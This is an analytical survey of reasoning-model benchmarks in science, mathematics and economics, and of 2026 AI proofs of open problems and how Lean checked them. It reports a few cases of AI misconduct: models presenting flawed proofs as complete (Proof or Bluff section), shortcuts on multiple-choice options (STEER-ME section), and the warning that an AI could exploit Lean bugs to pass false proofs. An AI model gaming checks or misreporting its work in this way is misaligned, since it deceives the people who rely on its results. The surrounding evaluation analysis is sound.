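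If experts dispute about 15% of the answers, a model that gave the best available answer every time might score only around 85%. Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 74.2%, may therefore be about 11 points below the highest achievable score rather than 26. The highest achievable score could be above 85%, since the answer key may be right in many of the disputed cases.

HLE scores from different setups are also easy to confuse. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that people often compare results on the full test with results on the text-only questions, and that many rankings leave out tools altogether. A model that can search the web has a clear advantage on a question about a hummingbird's tendons, so o1's 8.0% and Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% aren't directly comparable. Refusals also affect scores. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Artificial Analysis's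 run, and its 53% score includes the fallback model's answers.

### FrontierScience

In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's replacement for GPQA, which has an Olympiad set of 100 public questions with short answers and a Research set of 60 public tasks with longer answers. They held back several hundred more to detect contamination.

Forty-two former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the Olympiad questions. In one question, a small body stays at rest relative to two larger bodies that orbit each other, and the solver must give a formula for its distance from their centre of mass.

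For the Research set, 45 scientists wrote problems from their own fields that should take a researcher at least three to five hours. One problem is to explain how altering certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye changes its electronic structure, colour and reactivity. GPT-5 marks each answer against the task's ten-point scheme, and an answer with at least seven points counts as a success. On the dye problem, an answer earns one point for explaining why the traditional one-step synthesis gives chemists little control over those nitrogen atoms, and half a point if it mentions only that the method has limits.

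GPT-5.2 scored 77.1% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set. Gemini 3 Pro came within a point of it on the Olympiad set, and the older GPT-5 tied with it on the Research set. At lower reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 scored 67.5% on the Olympiad set and 18% on the Research set, where the difference is only about four tasks out of 60. OpenAI's earlier model o3 did slightly worse on the Research set at high effort than at medium.

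These results suggest that reasoning models were much weaker on open-ended research problems than on questions with one short answer. But the two sets also differ in difficulty, subject mix and how strictly answers are marked, and the seven-point threshold gives no credit to an answer that earns six. OpenAI also did not have human experts take the test, so it is unclear whether 25% is low for a specialist working outside their narrow area. Because the question writers discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's internal models could solve, the scores probably understate those models relative to competing models.

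### CritPt

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that asks for research-level physics work with answers a program can check. CritPt stands for "Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test". According to Epoch AI, more than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions wrote its 71 unpublished challenges. Each resembles a first research project for someone entering the field. The team also broke the challenges into about 190 smaller checkpoints so that testers can see how far a model gets.

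The first results were very low. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 9.1% of the problems in an independent run by Artificial Analysis, and GPT-5.1 came second with 4.9%. That is a difference of about three problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's run and 76% on FrontierScience's Olympiad questions, so high scores on graduate-level multiple choice were a poor guide to whether a model could solve a physics problem from start to finish.

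The CritPt dataset has since been revised as CritPt v2, and Artificial Analysis keeps its results on the original separate. Models work without an agent framework in the original test, but in v2 they can write and run code, which makes long calculations easier and more reliable. A higher score on v2 would therefore not by itself show better reasoning about physics. The current Intelligence Index uses only a "hard subset" of v2, possibly because the easier problems no longer separate the leading models.

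### Research tasks that need tools

The latest science tests are even less like exams. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks from fields including biology, physics and earth science. A model uses a computer to work on each task, running programs and inspecting data, and automatic tests check the result.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% on this test and GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6%. The two models are less than 1.5 points apart on GPQA Diamond, so GPQA scores would have shown almost none of this improvement. Anthropic later listed 74.6% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra, slightly above OpenAI's figure for that model.

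Scores on other tests rose much less between the same two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra gained 4.8 points on GeneBench Pro, reaching 37.1%, and 0.4 points on LifeSciBench, reaching 60.3%. The jump on Terminal-Bench-Science is not a measure of general scientific ability, because success there also depends on skill with software. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of longer reasoning.

### Reasoning or specialised knowledge?

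From the New World argues that companies mislabel GPQA when they call it a reasoning test. GPQA's designers chose questions that clever people from other fields could not answer, so on this view it tests narrow expertise by definition. Wang, Lin and colleagues at OpenAI make a milder version of the point, writing that tests such as MMLU and GPQA "largely target knowledge retrieval or recognition of well-known scientific concepts". HLE is open to the same criticism, since its rules allow questions on precise historical details, trivia and local customs.

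Vals AI takes the opposite view and describes GPQA as requiring "deep understanding and reasoning rather than fact recall or search". The non-experts' results can also support this view, since they got only about a third of the questions right even with access to the web. If the questions had depended on isolated facts, the non-experts could have looked many of them up. They probably lacked a mixture of background knowledge and practice in applying it. A reader of From the New World with a doctorate in organic chemistry made a similar point about one question. The reader suspected that most chemists would reach its answer, 16, only by writing out all the possible products.

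In Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.6% with its thinking mode off. GPT-4o scored 53.8% using about as many tokens per question, and o1 scored 73.2% using more than twice as many. Better knowledge from pretraining could explain Claude Opus 4.5's higher score, but the model had also been through reasoning training, which may have improved its short answers.

The effort experiment on FrontierScience is better evidence for reasoning. GPT-5.2 had the same weights at every setting and could not browse the web, so it must have gained almost ten points on the Olympiad questions by using the knowledge it already had more effectively. That could still include recalling more, because a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to bring up a relevant fact. Even on the question about the small body at rest between two orbiting ones, a model could either derive the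 answer or recall it, because the answer is the standard approximation for the position of the Lagrange point L3.

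## Mathematics: from contest answers to proofs and open problems

Reasoning models made their largest early gains in mathematics. At launch, o1 led GPT-4o by 65 points on the AIME, compared with 27 on GPQA Diamond. Testers have since moved from contest answers to written proofs, and in 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But as the problems became harder, testers ran non-reasoning models on them for comparison less often.

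### Why mathematics came first

A program can grade a contest answer by comparing two numbers. Because nobody has to read the working, developers can run reinforcement learning on mathematics problems at a huge scale. They use the same comparison to grade the exam that tests the model.

GPT-4o also had more room for improvement on the AIME than on GPQA Diamond. This only partly explains o1's larger gain on the AIME, because o1 made 72% fewer errors than GPT-4o there and only 54% fewer on GPQA. The reduction was at least as large on GPQA's physics questions as on the AIME, so mathematics probably benefited both from easy checking and from problems in which each step depends on the one before.

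A model that guesses a pattern from a few small cases can earn the full reward in training and full marks on the exam, so a high AIME score doesn't establish that it can prove its answers.

### Short answers and the end of the AIME

DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison than GPT-4o and o1. The company built its non-reasoning model V3 and its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained base. With one answer per question, V3 scored 39% on the 2024 AIME and R1 scored 80%. Differences in pretraining can't explain that gap, but longer reasoning wasn't the only difference in the models' later training.

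The AIME soon became too easy to rank the leading models, though it can still identify weak ones. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.7% on that year's exam, and 99.5% when it could run Python code. By December, GPT-5.2 had answered every question correctly without tools. A perfect score on 30 questions has a Wilson interval from 89% to 100%, and a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get a perfect score about a fifth of the time.

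### Full proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad has six problems, each requiring a written proof and worth seven points. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the new problems to leading reasoning models soon after the contest in March, before the solutions could have entered any training data. Experienced human judges marked the proofs. In the first round, every model averaged less than 5%, or about two points out of 42, including R1, despite its 80% on the AIME.

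The judges found unjustified steps and general claims that rested on a few small cases. Models usually presented these failed proofs as complete solutions. One would expect this from training that rewards only the final number. However, olympiad problems are much harder than AIME problems, so the drop from 80% to under 5% reflects changes in both format and difficulty. The study had no non-reasoning model for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released days after the contest, scored about 24% when the researchers added it, so part of the weakness disappeared with the next model.

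The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) followed in July, with six problems and the same 42 points. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each entered an experimental reasoning model, and each model solved five problems for 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. The official judges marked Google DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they used for students, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its model's proofs. Epoch AI recommends the official procedure as a model for other fields because it used standards that human graders had refined over decades.

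The time limit did not restrict how much computation a system could use. Google DeepMind's system explored many lines of reasoning in parallel, which a student cannot do. The models publicly available that month did much worse. MathArena, which also ran the tests in *Proof or Bluff?*, tried several of them on the same six problems. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 13 points, below the bronze threshold of 19, even with a procedure that selected the best of 32 attempts at each problem. The gold-medal systems therefore differed from it in more than the number of samples, but the companies did not publish enough detail to show how much of the difference came from better training and how much from more inference compute.

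### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, like the AIME, has answers that a program can check, but its problems are far harder. Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate to early research level, and the answers are large numbers or other definite mathematical objects that a model is very unlikely to guess. When the test came out in November 2024, every model tested scored under 2%, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Their scores were too close to zero to show the lead that o1-preview had over GPT-4o on the AIME.

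A month later, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for an early version of o3. The version it released in April 2025 scored about 10% in an independent run. The first score was a poor guide to the released model's performance, but the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI exaggerated, because the two runs used different sets of problems and probably different amounts of inference compute.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of 50 research-level problems by professional mathematicians, some of which could take an expert weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an October 2025 test of three settings that use a lot of inference compute: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy. The models could search the web and run code. Epoch left out two problems it had published as samples. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the other 48 (13%), a record, and Gemini solved five. The 95% Wilson interval for six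 out of 48 runs from 6% to 25%, so GPT-5 Pro's lead over Gemini could easily be due to chance.

Epoch then ran GPT-5 Pro again with its usual testing software. The model again solved six problems, four of which it had also solved in the first run, so it solved eight across the two runs. A single run on problems this hard can miss many that a model can sometimes solve.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions, so it could have trained on them. GPT-5 Pro solved only three of those 28, compared with five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. The numbers are small, but one would expect the opposite pattern if OpenAI had trained on its copies.

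The answer key was a bigger problem. In 2026, an audit corrected errors in 42% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 4, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts. By comparison, experts dispute about 15% of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The mistakes probably survived because few people can solve a research-level problem, and checking one may take days. Scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

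Earlier comparisons between models therefore mostly stand, but the old percentages were too low. GPT-5 Pro's 13% and the 31% with which GPT-5.2 Pro took the Tier 4 record in January 2026 both come from the uncorrected test, so neither is comparable with a score on the corrected version, FrontierMath v2.

Epoch AI has also followed its own advice to set unsolved problems, in a collection called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Such a test needs no answer key, so it avoids the errors that the audit corrected.

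### The open problems of 2026

The first well-known problem solved by a language model was the Erdős unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its result in May 2026, exactly six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

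In September, OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by forming a singularity in finite time. An internal model did the work as a team of 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Each agent was a copy of the model and could message the others.

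According to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. That is more than a million times the tens of thousands of tokens a reasoning model might write on a hard exam question. It would cost about $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, though OpenAI used a different model, which has no public price.

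OpenAI began this work after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work and that the proofs differ significantly. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's sessions had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. Contamination was possible even though the problem was unsolved, because an unpublished partial answer existed.

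In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so about 9% produced a result (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Dent reported that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

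Each result took a modest amount of computation. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. This average excludes failed attempts. If all 4,000 attempts took three hours each, OpenAI used about 32 hours of thinking for each problem on which it made progress.

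One result from October was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes below n grows only about as fast as √n. OpenAI's model proved a weaker form, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in which the error grows no faster than roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10²⁴, ignoring smaller factors, the bound is 10²¹ under the weaker form and 10¹² under the full hypothesis. The proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have since worked through the proof, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs.

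Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis in November, along with a more general version. The human contribution was much larger than in October. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes repeated attempts in which Alpöge's expertise played a major role. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his letter, in which he says that he had the idea of combining two methods that had worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI released a result he built on, to November 16.

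Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, according to the Grey Enlightenment blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the written-out argument is about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge expects others to shorten it a great deal.

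On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to it under smooth maps, which have no corners or breaks in either direction. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which have the same topology as the standard sphere but are not smoothly equivalent to it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) covers the six papers but has no figure for the computation behind them.

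Human mathematicians also contributed here, though less directly. One of the model's two proofs follows a programme that Morrison says she helped develop with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). That proof distinguishes the spheres using "lasagna modules", which the three had already defined.

### How anyone knows the proofs are right

The judges of *Proof or Bluff?* could read a proof of a page or two, but nobody can referee 60,000 pages in a reasonable time. Most confidence in the large results of 2026 therefore comes from Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the rules. The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians care about, so people still have to check the statement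 and its definitions.

The Riemann hypothesis was easy to state formally because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement that experts had vetted. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how volunteers checked Alpöge's 17-million-line proof within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. They ran these checkers on an exported copy that could not execute any code hidden in the original files.

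The October results had less support. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote about them days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Some results also depend on others in the release. The proof on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two of them.

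Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that so far nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, while several without one have been wrong. He also warns that Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such bugs. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof address this risk because they come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

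The Lean proof of the Poincaré result establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. It does not cover the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. It uses the one of the two routes that Morrison did not help develop.

### What the open problems can show about inference compute

These results show what the AIME could not, that reasoning models can produce correct arguments thousands of steps long, so their gains in mathematics are not confined to short answers. But Lean can still check these arguments automatically, and success in mathematics does not show that training on it helps in other subjects.

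The results don't measure how much the extra inference compute contributed, because OpenAI combined a better model with a very large compute budget. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that it began the September effort partly because of a "step change in performance" in its internal model. Separating the two effects would require giving the same problems to the same model with less compute, or to an older model with the same compute, and nobody has published either run. Such a test also becomes harder once a proof is public, because later models may learn it in training.

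The Riemann hypothesis comes closest to a repeated trial. In September OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, including this one, and did not announce a proof. Ten weeks later, Alpöge and Claude had one. But the two attempts used models from different companies and different amounts of human guidance, and Alpöge could build on new mathematics that OpenAI had released in the meantime. The difference in outcome can't be attributed to any one of these factors.

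OpenAI's 4,000 problems would make a better experiment because the company knows how many it tried as well as how many it solved, whereas most announcements mention only successes. Running the same list at a tenth of the budget, and again with an older model, would show how much each change affected the success rate. A huge budget may not always be necessary, since the average success cost about as much as a few hours of a consumer service.

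### Slower progress on elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution whose coordinates are fractions, and similar constructions give infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its solutions this way. This curve has rank 1, and most curves have rank 0 or 1. Mathematicians have searched for decades for curves of high rank.

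People took 18 years to raise the record rank of an elliptic curve to at least 29, and Claude then found curves of rank 30 and 31, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. Claude beat the human record in days, Bischoff reported in September in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. A month later, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the 32 points, so anyone with a computer can check them.

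Quanta Magazine called the race a sign of "AI's current limits". The record rose by three in a few months, but the searches relied on a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and the advances were small compared with the proof of a famous conjecture. Being able to check results easily evidently isn't enough for a breakthrough. Curves of very high rank are extremely rare, and a longer chain of reasoning helps only if it leads to a better way of finding them. Mathematicians still don't know whether the rank has any upper limit.

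## Economics questions: impressions, exams and predictions of research findings

Some economics questions work like mathematics problems, in which the answer follows from stated assumptions. Others depend on evidence about how people and markets behave. Reasoning models have scored well ahead of other models on problems that call for a derivation. It is harder to tell whether they judge contested evidence better, partly because economists disagree about the answers to many of the questions that depend on it.

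### One economist's test of o1

On the day OpenAI announced o1, it published *Tyler Cowen* (2024), a statement in which Cowen, an economist, said that as far as he could tell, o1 had a good answer to "any economics question". He gave an example on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Ask ChatGPT o1-preview, fiscal theory of the price level edition*. An economist had once said that the fiscal theory of the price level becomes more true as governments approach insolvency, and Cowen asked o1-preview to reconstruct why someone might think so.

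The theory starts from the condition that the real value of a government's debt has to equal S, the present value of its future budget surpluses. The debt, B, is fixed in money, so its real value is B/P, where P is the price level, and the condition is B/P = S. If the government owes 100 and its future surpluses are worth only 80 at today's prices, P has to rise by 25%.

o1-preview answered that a solvent government can raise taxes or cut spending until S matches its debt, which leaves the central bank free to determine the price level. A government near insolvency can't raise S any further, so prices have to adjust instead. This is a clear and relevant argument, but it has a gap. o1-preview called the price level the only variable left to adjust, although a government in that position can also default, and inflation does not shrink debts that it owes in a foreign currency. Cowen's question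 also supplied the conclusion, so the model only had to find an argument for it.

Cowen ended by asking what percentage of professional economists would have given a better answer. He did not collect answers from any economists, or from GPT-4o, so his post doesn't provide enough evidence to answer that question.

An expert's impression is still useful evidence. Cowen could judge an explanation that no program could have graded, and his example shows that o1-preview could sometimes produce a good one, but not how often. An economist who tries 20 questions has about a one-in-twenty chance of liking every answer from a model that fails on 14% of such questions. The questions an economist thinks of may also be easier or harder than the ones other people would ask.

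Korinek (2024), another economist, reported more of the failures. In *LLMs Learn to Collaborate and Reason*, Korinek gave o1-preview a formula that links the interest rate on long-term debt to expected future short-term rates, and asked for a linear approximation. After 53 seconds of reasoning, the model found that the long-term rate's deviation from its normal level is a weighted sum of the short-term rates' deviations. The weight for the rate s periods ahead is (1 − k)kˢ, where k is a constant between 0 and 1, so the weights shrink with s and sum to one. The model's answer is right except that it left out the symbol for expectations.

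Korinek called this far beyond what earlier models could do. But his prompt included the hint that both interest rates have the same normal level, and o1-preview struggled without it. Even with the hint, the model sometimes made mistakes, though it corrected many of them when he pointed them out. o1-preview also wrote code to solve a standard model of economic growth, which earlier language models had failed to do. Such a tool could save a good deal of time for a researcher who can check its work, but it might be much less useful to a student who doesn't know which hint to give.

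### Textbook microeconomics

The standard exams could not test Cowen's claim. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) points out that GPQA has no economics questions. The economics questions in MMLU are undergraduate multiple choice, and GPT-4o was already close to MMLU's ceiling.

Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) built *STEER-ME*, a test of basic microeconomics. They divided the subject into 58 skills, such as finding a consumer's demand or the output that maximises a firm's profit. For each skill they tested, they wrote template questions by hand and had a language model reword them for different settings, so a question about textbooks might become one about hockey sticks. A program then filled in random numbers and calculated the answer. Because the program can keep producing new questions, contamination is less of a concern than on a fixed exam.

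Among the 27 models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview was the most accurate on all 13 skills it was tested on. It did well even on profit maximisation, where every other model scored close to chance.

The other models often solved an easier problem than the one asked. One skill tested was finding the cheapest set of goods that gives a consumer a fixed level of satisfaction. In about half of its wrong answers, GPT-4o instead found the most satisfying set that a fixed budget can buy. Students learn that calculation too, and someone who couldn't solve the original problem might easily accept the result.

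The models also took advantage of the multiple-choice format. In one question, the owner of a wallet company has 3.3 units of capital and must decide how much to add. With the question's numbers, the best addition x is where the extra revenue from a little more capital equals its extra cost:

1.81 × (3.3 + x)^(−0.55) = 2x

On a profit-maximisation question whose solution is x = 0.44, GPT-4o calculated the profit for each of the four answer options and chose the highest, instead of solving for x. Raman and colleagues found this shortcut in every correct answer they spot-checked from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on profit maximisation. When they hid the options until the model had finished its working, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

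o1-preview may have used the same shortcut. In another version of the test, the researchers sometimes replaced the correct option with "No other option is correct." On those questions o1-preview's accuracy dropped by 15.1 points, compared with 20.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.2 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's smaller drop is not a sign of better economics, since it had fewer correct answers to lose. The researchers did not run o1-preview with hidden options or with free-text answers, a format in which no model they tested exceeded 10% on these problems. Its lead over the other models is therefore well supported for multiple choice, but they didn't establish how much of it would remain without the options.

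### Graduate problems with one answer

Akimitsu wrote a harder test, the Graduate Economic Reasoning Benchmark. Its 60 microeconomics problems cover topics such as monopoly, bargaining and the supply of labour. A typical problem is about 226 words long. The answer may be a number, a formula or a category, and there are no options to choose from. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that developers can't train models on them, although models may have trained on older exams that contain some of the same ideas.

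Each problem comes in two versions, one of which contains an extra passage of about 37 words that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. Akimitsu asked each version with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation," for a total of 240 prompts. Thirty-eight models answered each prompt five times, which left 45,402 usable answers after Akimitsu excluded those that were cut off or failed. Another model, Grok 4.3, marked most of the answers against the worked solutions. A second model marked a sample of 2,634 answers and agreed with Grok 4.3 on 97.6% of them.

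Akimitsu left every model on its default settings and sorted the models by whether they produced separate reasoning tokens. The last column of this table is calculated from the scores and shows the share of each group's correct answers that was lost when the problem contained the irrelevant passage.

| Model's default behaviour | Models | Clean problems (%) | With irrelevant passage (%) | Loss in points | Share of correct answers lost |
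|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 17 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but does not | 16 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 23% |
| Has no reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 | 31% |

On the clean problems, the models that reason by default scored 22 points higher than those with no reasoning mode. The gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone because the groups contain different models. The first group includes GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7 Max. The second has only five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and its smaller "Lite" version, which are older and would probably have scored lower anyway. Better pretraining, larger size and newer data could all contribute to the gap.

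The middle group includes strong models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which were trained to reason but did not do so by default. Some of them wrote out their steps in the visible answer instead. The 12-point gap between this group and the top one therefore does not isolate the effect of reasoning either. A better test would turn reasoning on and off in the same model, as researchers have done with actuarial exams.

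One part of Akimitsu's design does support a causal estimate. Every model answered the same problems with and without a request for an explanation, so differences between models can't account for the result. The request raised accuracy by 6.2 points. It roughly doubled the length of answers from models with no reasoning mode, but added only about 10% for those that already reasoned. This is good evidence that writing more can help with economics problems. However, the 6.2 points are an average over all the models, and asking for an explanation is different from training a model to reason.

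The study did not test any of the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. The best model it tested answered 83.4% of the clean problems correctly.

### The irrelevant passage

Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the passage lowered the share of answers with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. The answers still looked sound, because the final answer followed from the written reasoning about as often as before. Asking for the explanation did not noticeably reduce the damage.

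The estimates are too imprecise to support Akimitsu's conclusion that reasoning ability gives no protection against such passages. The losses of 11.4, 12.8 and 13.9 points do not differ significantly (p = 0.67). But in the regression, models with no reasoning mode lost 2.6 points more than those that reason by default, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 points less to 8.7 points more, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

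Comparing losses in points also puts the better models at a disadvantage, because a model can only lose problems it could otherwise solve, and the weaker models had fewer of those. Relative to the clean problems, scores fell by nearly a third for models with no reasoning mode and by about a sixth for models that reason by default. This suggests that reasoning gives some protection, but Akimitsu did not test whether the relative difference is significant, and the groups still contain different models.

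The reasoning models were also slightly less consistent when the passage was present, while those without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Voting corrects varied errors more easily than repeated ones, but the difference in consistency was only a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1, so any benefit would probably be small.

It is unclear how unusual a loss of 12 points is, because Akimitsu did not give the problems to economists or students, who may also be distracted by details that look important. Because the problems are private, only researchers who agree not to publish them can check whether each passage is irrelevant. They could also look at the problem that the models answered correctly just 0.3% of the time, which may be extremely hard or have a faulty answer key. The finding does fit the results of other tests in which researchers changed the wording of familiar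 questions.

### Predicting what a study found

In empirical economics, unlike in a derivation, accepting the assumptions rarely means having to accept the result. For example, a higher minimum wage makes workers more expensive, which may reduce employment. But if a dominant employer had been holding wages down, a higher minimum may attract more workers and increase employment. Theory allows either result, so an economist has to judge which is more likely in a particular place and time.

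*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgement with 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers, all later published in leading economics and finance journals. A model reads a cause, an outcome and a short description of the setting, then predicts whether the study reported a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect or mixed results. A prediction is correct if it matches the result of the authors' preferred analysis, which another good study might contradict.

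In a harder version, the model also sees the result of a related study from a different setting. For example, it may be told that a larger subsidy increased the take-up of insurance in a Chinese province and have to predict the effect of a subsidy in an American health-insurance programme. The two results differ in 124 of the 415 pairs of studies, but in only 50 does one study show an increase and the other a decrease. In a final version, the researchers falsify the result of the related study without telling the model.

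This table shows accuracy in percent for four of the 19 models and for the average of all 19.

| Model | Economics finding alone | With a related study | Pairs with different results | Related result falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 64.6 | 33.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8 | 90.6 | 80.6 | 87.7 |
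| Average of 19 models | 69.0 | 74.7 | 44.3 | 58.7 |

On the economics findings alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.9%, marginally better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Akimitsu classifies both as reasoning by default, but not Claude Opus 4.6. The results are consistent with a benefit from reasoning, but the Gemini models and Claude come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

Memory is another possible explanation. Given only the description of the setting, the cause and the outcome, Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the title, an author and the journal for 78% of 68 sampled papers, while GPT-4o could do so for 6%. Lee and colleagues found that a given model was not reliably more accurate on papers it could name, but 68 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect.

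They also tested the models on 101 further pairs in which the paper to be predicted came out after August 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell to 82.2% on these and GPT-4o's to 58.4%, so Gemini's lead was 24 points, compared with 26 on the original pairs. Some of the new papers may have circulated earlier as drafts, but memory of published results doesn't seem to explain most of the lead.

### When a related finding misleads

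The low average of 44% on pairs with different results is partly unavoidable. The two studies agree in 70% of all pairs, so a sensible forecaster would give the related result some weight. Such a forecaster would then do worse on the pairs where that result is misleading, and selecting those pairs afterwards makes it look bad.

It is better to compare predictions made with and without the related study. When its result differed from the one being predicted, seeing the study lowered average accuracy from 55.8% to 44.3%. When the two results agreed, it raised accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7%. Over all the pairs, accuracy hardly changed, from 75.1% to 74.7%, so the models on average gained nothing from this useful evidence. Copying the related result would have scored 70.1%, which is higher than GPT-4o's score.

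The models also differed widely in accuracy. The average includes very small models such as Llama 3.2 1B, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 80.6% of the pairs with different results. A language model can evidently make good use of a related finding, though most of those tested did not.

Lee and colleagues also varied how much the same model reasoned, using subsets of 100 questions. Raising GPT-5 from minimal to low effort improved its accuracy on pairs with different results and on falsified ones, but further effort brought no consistent gain. When GPT models were raised from low to high effort or reasoning was switched on in Claude Haiku, accuracy with falsified results fell by 9.7 points on average, and the models accepted the false result correspondingly more often. This may be because a longer chain of thought gives a model more opportunity to find an explanation for whatever it has been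 told. The samples are small, but the pattern differs from that in competition mathematics, where o1's accuracy kept rising as it used more compute.

### Findings of no effect

The models did worst when a study had found no significant effect. On average across versions of the test, they identified 19% of these cases, less than the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four answers. They identified 78% of the increases and 64% of the decreases.

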